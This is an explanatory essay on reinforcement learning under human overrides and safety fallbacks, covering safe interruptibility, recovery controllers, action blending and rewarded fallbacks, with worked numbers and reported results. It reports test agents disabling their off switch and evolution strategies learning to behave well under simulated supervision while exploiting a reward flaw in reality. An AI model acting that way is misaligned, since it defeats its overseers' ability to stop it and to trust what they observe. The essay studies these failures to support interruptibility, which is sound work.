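Some overrides should not change how the controller learns to act. Suppose a vehicle earns 10 points for taking a park path and 7 for taking the street beside it. On half of its trips through the park, a gardener stops it by remote control to let a mower pass, and it earns only 2. The path then averages (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points, so the controller switches to the street, even though the operator regards the mowing as temporary and still wants the vehicle to use the park.

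Orseau and Armstrong describe a similar problem with a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them inside. If people shut it down and carry it in whenever it rains, it learns to stay inside. The researchers also worry that a learner might disable its own stop button.

They call a learner *safely interruptible* if it eventually chooses as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their model, I(s) is the chance that situation s calls for an interruption, and π_INT is the policy that then takes over. The machine follows

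θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

where π is the learner's own policy and θ is the probability that the machine obeys the interruption. Safe interruptibility requires that, for every I and every π_INT, some schedule of θ rises to 1 while π becomes optimal in the situations that the interrupted machine meets.

Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa, another standard algorithm, does not. Both estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action in each situation, but they move the estimate towards different targets:

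Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the next situation, whatever the machine does there, while Sarsa uses the action the machine actually takes. Suppose that at the park entrance, driving on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2, and the gardener stops the vehicle half the time. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the park at 10 even when the gardener stops the vehicle, while Sarsa averages the two values and settles around 6. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing the next action, a′, from the learner's own policy instead of using what the machine did.

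Q-learning gets this right only if the log records stopping as the executed action. If the log records "drive on" with a return of 2 instead, the stops look like a property of the park, and Q-learning also arrives at 6.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, which rules out irreparable accidents. It also assumes bounded rewards, suitably shrinking learning rates, and a learner that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. To explore that much, the machine must sometimes ignore interruptions. In one schedule from the proof, with its constant set to 1, the probability θ of obeying an interruption is 1 − 1/log t. After a million steps, the machine therefore still ignores about 7% of interruptions, which might be tolerable for routine interruptions but not for those meant to prevent injury.

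Several learners can also affect one another's experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to such groups. In its method, agents that can detect interruptions discard the affected observations.

#### Which learners respond to overrides

Whether an algorithm responds to overrides depends on the quantity it optimises, not on whether it learns off-policy, like Q-learning, or about the policy it is following, like Sarsa. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show that the repaired Sarsa still evaluates its current policy yet ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, do respond to overrides because they change that total.

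In one small simulated test world, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In another, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later moves erratic. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa did badly there because they drank the whisky and ignored its effect on their actions.

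A delivery vehicle could have both problems. It should ignore the gardener but learn that a worn brake delivers only half the commanded force. The log can separate the two cases. The learner should train on the executed action in the gardener's case and on the commanded action in the brake's, so that the weak braking counts as part of the environment.

A third experiment shows a risk of running fitness gates in a simulator. A supervisor simulated the policy and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward there. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved properly in simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning exploited it in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's result is preferable, despite its lower score, because it exposes the faulty reward.

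### Learning with a recovery controller

An engineer can also train the fallback. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) trains a critic to estimate the risk of breaking a safety limit and hands control to a recovery policy when the risk passes a threshold. According to *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv et al., 2026), Recovery RL deliberately stores the task policy's proposed action with the result of the recovery action that replaced it. This treats the recovery policy as part of the environment. It is consistent for an off-policy Q-learner, whose estimates then give the value of proposing an action while the recovery policy can override it. Those estimates are wrong if someone later removes the recovery policy.

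The same records bias PPO, which assumes that the current policy chose every action. Importance weights can't correct this when the recovery controller always gives the same command in the same situation, because it then has no probability density to divide by. Daneshmand and colleagues' method, SafeExplorer, leaves those steps out of the policy update:

gradient = average of [ return × Σ ∇ log π(a | s) ], summed over the steps where the policy acted

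The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in weights that makes an action more likely. Changing the policy's weights can't change what the recovery controller does in a given situation, so the recovery controller's actions need no such term. The rewards that follow a rescue still count towards the return. The proof covers only triggers that depend on the situation alone, which excludes triggers that inspect the proposed command, such as the Neural Simplex Architecture's. This is another reason to log why control changed.

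The method also discourages rescues. Steps under recovery earn no reward during training, so a successful rescue that lasts k steps is worth γᵏ times the value of the situation where the policy resumes. If that situation is worth 16 and γ is 0.99, a 20-step rescue is worth 13.1 and a 159-step rescue only 3.2. A decision that makes a rescue necessary therefore gets less credit than one that avoids it.

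Finally, the policy learns to imitate the recovery controller, but only from successful rescues. This filter mattered most for a four-legged robot called Ant, where about 9% of rescues ended in a fall. The full method reached the target reward in all ten runs, while versions without the filter reached it in at most two.

The table gives average falls over ten simulated training runs. The last column adds the falls that occurred while training the recovery controller.

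| Robot | PPO | SafeExplorer | Training the recovery controller | Reduction in main training | Reduction with all falls counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1, a four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

Daneshmand and colleagues point out that the recovery controller can train in a simulator or a controlled rig, where falls do little harm, and that many later runs can share it. If its training is divided among 40 runs, the reductions are 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold.

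Counting every fall also changes the comparison with other methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which has no recovery controller and learns under a limit on falls, fell 17 times on HalfCheetah and 838 times on Ant, compared with 183 and 18,589 for SafeExplorer. But CPO's policies earned 28% and 57% less reward, and on Go1 CPO fell more than twice as often as PPO. A recovery controller is therefore easiest to justify when it already exists, or when falls during its own training do little damage.

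A poor recovery controller can be worse than none. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, training with PPO alone led to about 38,000 falls. Daneshmand and colleagues tested recovery controllers from 200 states in which the robot would almost certainly fall without help. With one that saved the robot in 97% of these cases, it fell 9,634 times during training, although the reward was 25% lower. With two others, which saved it in 72% and 58% of cases, the robot fell about 120,000 and 116,000 times, roughly three times as often as with no recovery controller, and learned almost nothing. This is probably because each time the robot left the safe region, a recovery controller that often failed took over, and the policy got little practice of its own.

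The researchers recommend this kind of test before any training on the task, but it doesn't check the trigger. In earlier Walker2D runs with a badly chosen trigger, 61% of falls came in episodes where the recovery controller never took over.

### Blending instead of switching

An abrupt switch to the fallback interrupts learning in the situations where the policy most needs to learn. While the fallback acts, a small change in the policy's proposed action doesn't change what the vehicle does, so there is no gradient to follow. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, that when the fallback is treated as part of the environment, many different proposals lead to the same result, so the critic can't rank them.

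Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the two commands:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. To choose it, they start from the *safety margin*, the distance left over after a possible emergency stop. If the policy's command leaves an average margin of μ with standard deviation σ, and the safe command leaves a margin of M, the smallest sufficient weight is about

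λ = (βσ − μ) / (M − μ + βσ)

where β sets the accepted risk and is 1.645 for 5% with a normal distribution. The formula assumes that the margin changes in a straight line between the two commands.

For example, the road vehicle might be travelling at 10 metres per second, 11.5 metres from an obstacle. Its policy proposes an average acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 1. After 0.1 seconds, this would leave a margin of about 0.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, while full braking would leave 1.5 metres. The formula gives λ = 0.13, which lowers the average acceleration to 1.1 and reduces the random variation by 13%, so the vehicle explores less as it gets closer. The Simplex rule would allow full acceleration at 11.5 metres and require full braking just below 11.4.

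A blend has a weaker guarantee. A 5% risk at every step is far too high when the failure is a collision, so AutoSafe also keeps hard triggers. Blending can also fail when both commands are safe but their average is not. If the policy steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, averaging them may cause a collision with the post. As λ approaches 1, the learning signal fades just as it does after a switch.

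Cao and colleagues report stable learning and safety comparable to that of standard filters in several simulated tasks, and also trained a real cart to balance a pole. For the delivery vehicle, blending makes most sense as an early correction, with the braking rule kept unchanged as a backup.

### Paying the policy to fall back

A learner could also decide when to give up. The vehicle might earn more points for pulling over and asking for help than for a failed delivery, but fewer than for a successful one. This reward is hard to tune, as Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found with a task called SafeMaze in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*.

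SafeMaze is a simulated grid maze. A small neural network gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 50 steps and a fixed smaller reward for going to a safe square, which is always easy to reach. It gets nothing if it hits a wall or runs out of time. With a reward of 0.1 for the safe square, the network stopped using it. At 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 up, it quickly learned to go to the safe square every time.

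Falling back has a higher expected reward than attempting the maze whenever the chance of success is below the fallback reward. Early in training this is true almost everywhere. For example, a fallback reward of 0.4 is better than the expected reward from an attempt that succeeds 25% of the time. The network then stops attempting the maze and never gets better at it. The gradient also shrinks in proportion to the probability of not falling back, so a network that falls back 99.9% of the time gets almost no signal to change.

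The proposed fix, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

where c is the fallback reward. The logarithm makes rare successes count for much more. Suppose 16 attempts include one success, 14 fallbacks and one error. With c = 0.4, the success gets about 23 times the weight of each fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the fixed reward. If none of the 16 succeeds, there is still nothing to learn success from. In the maze, this method reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than the alternatives.

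The maze has no safety monitor, so the result concerns voluntary fallbacks, not overrides. It suggests that an operator should wait until the vehicle completes most trips before rewarding it for asking for help. The braking routine should not depend on that reward.

### Can retraining remove the need for the fallback?

Retraining on overridden cases clearly reduces the need for a fallback, but the experiments don't show that it eliminates that need. The retrained rover in the previous section still needed its fallback occasionally. Daneshmand and colleagues switched off recovery after training and counted no falls on HalfCheetah, 0.12 per episode on Ant and 0.39 per episode on Go1. Go1's return was also about 11% lower without recovery. On Walker2D, even with the best recovery controller, reward fell from 636 to 260. The policies were trained to maximize return with recovery active, so a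 policy could score well by relying on recovery.

A falling number of overrides is weak evidence that a policy no longer needs its recovery controller. SafeExplorer widens the safe region during training, so the recovery controller takes over less often even if the policy doesn't improve. By the end of training on HalfCheetah, the region included every state short of a fall, and recovery could no longer start. A policy can also avoid overrides by doing nothing, such as by keeping a delivery vehicle parked.

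Better evidence would come from a frozen policy, an unchanged trigger and normal returns. The operator can leave the fallback on during this test, because until the first takeover the vehicle does what it would have done without it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one trip in 1,000 needs the fallback, the vehicle would have to complete about 3,000 trips without a takeover. At six trips a day that takes 500 days, and any update to the policy would restart the count. A simulator is much faster but covers only the hazards that someone has put into it.

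Even a perfect record would be a poor reason to remove the braking routine. The routine does not reduce the vehicle's return if it never takes over, and the next frost or faulty update could make it necessary again.
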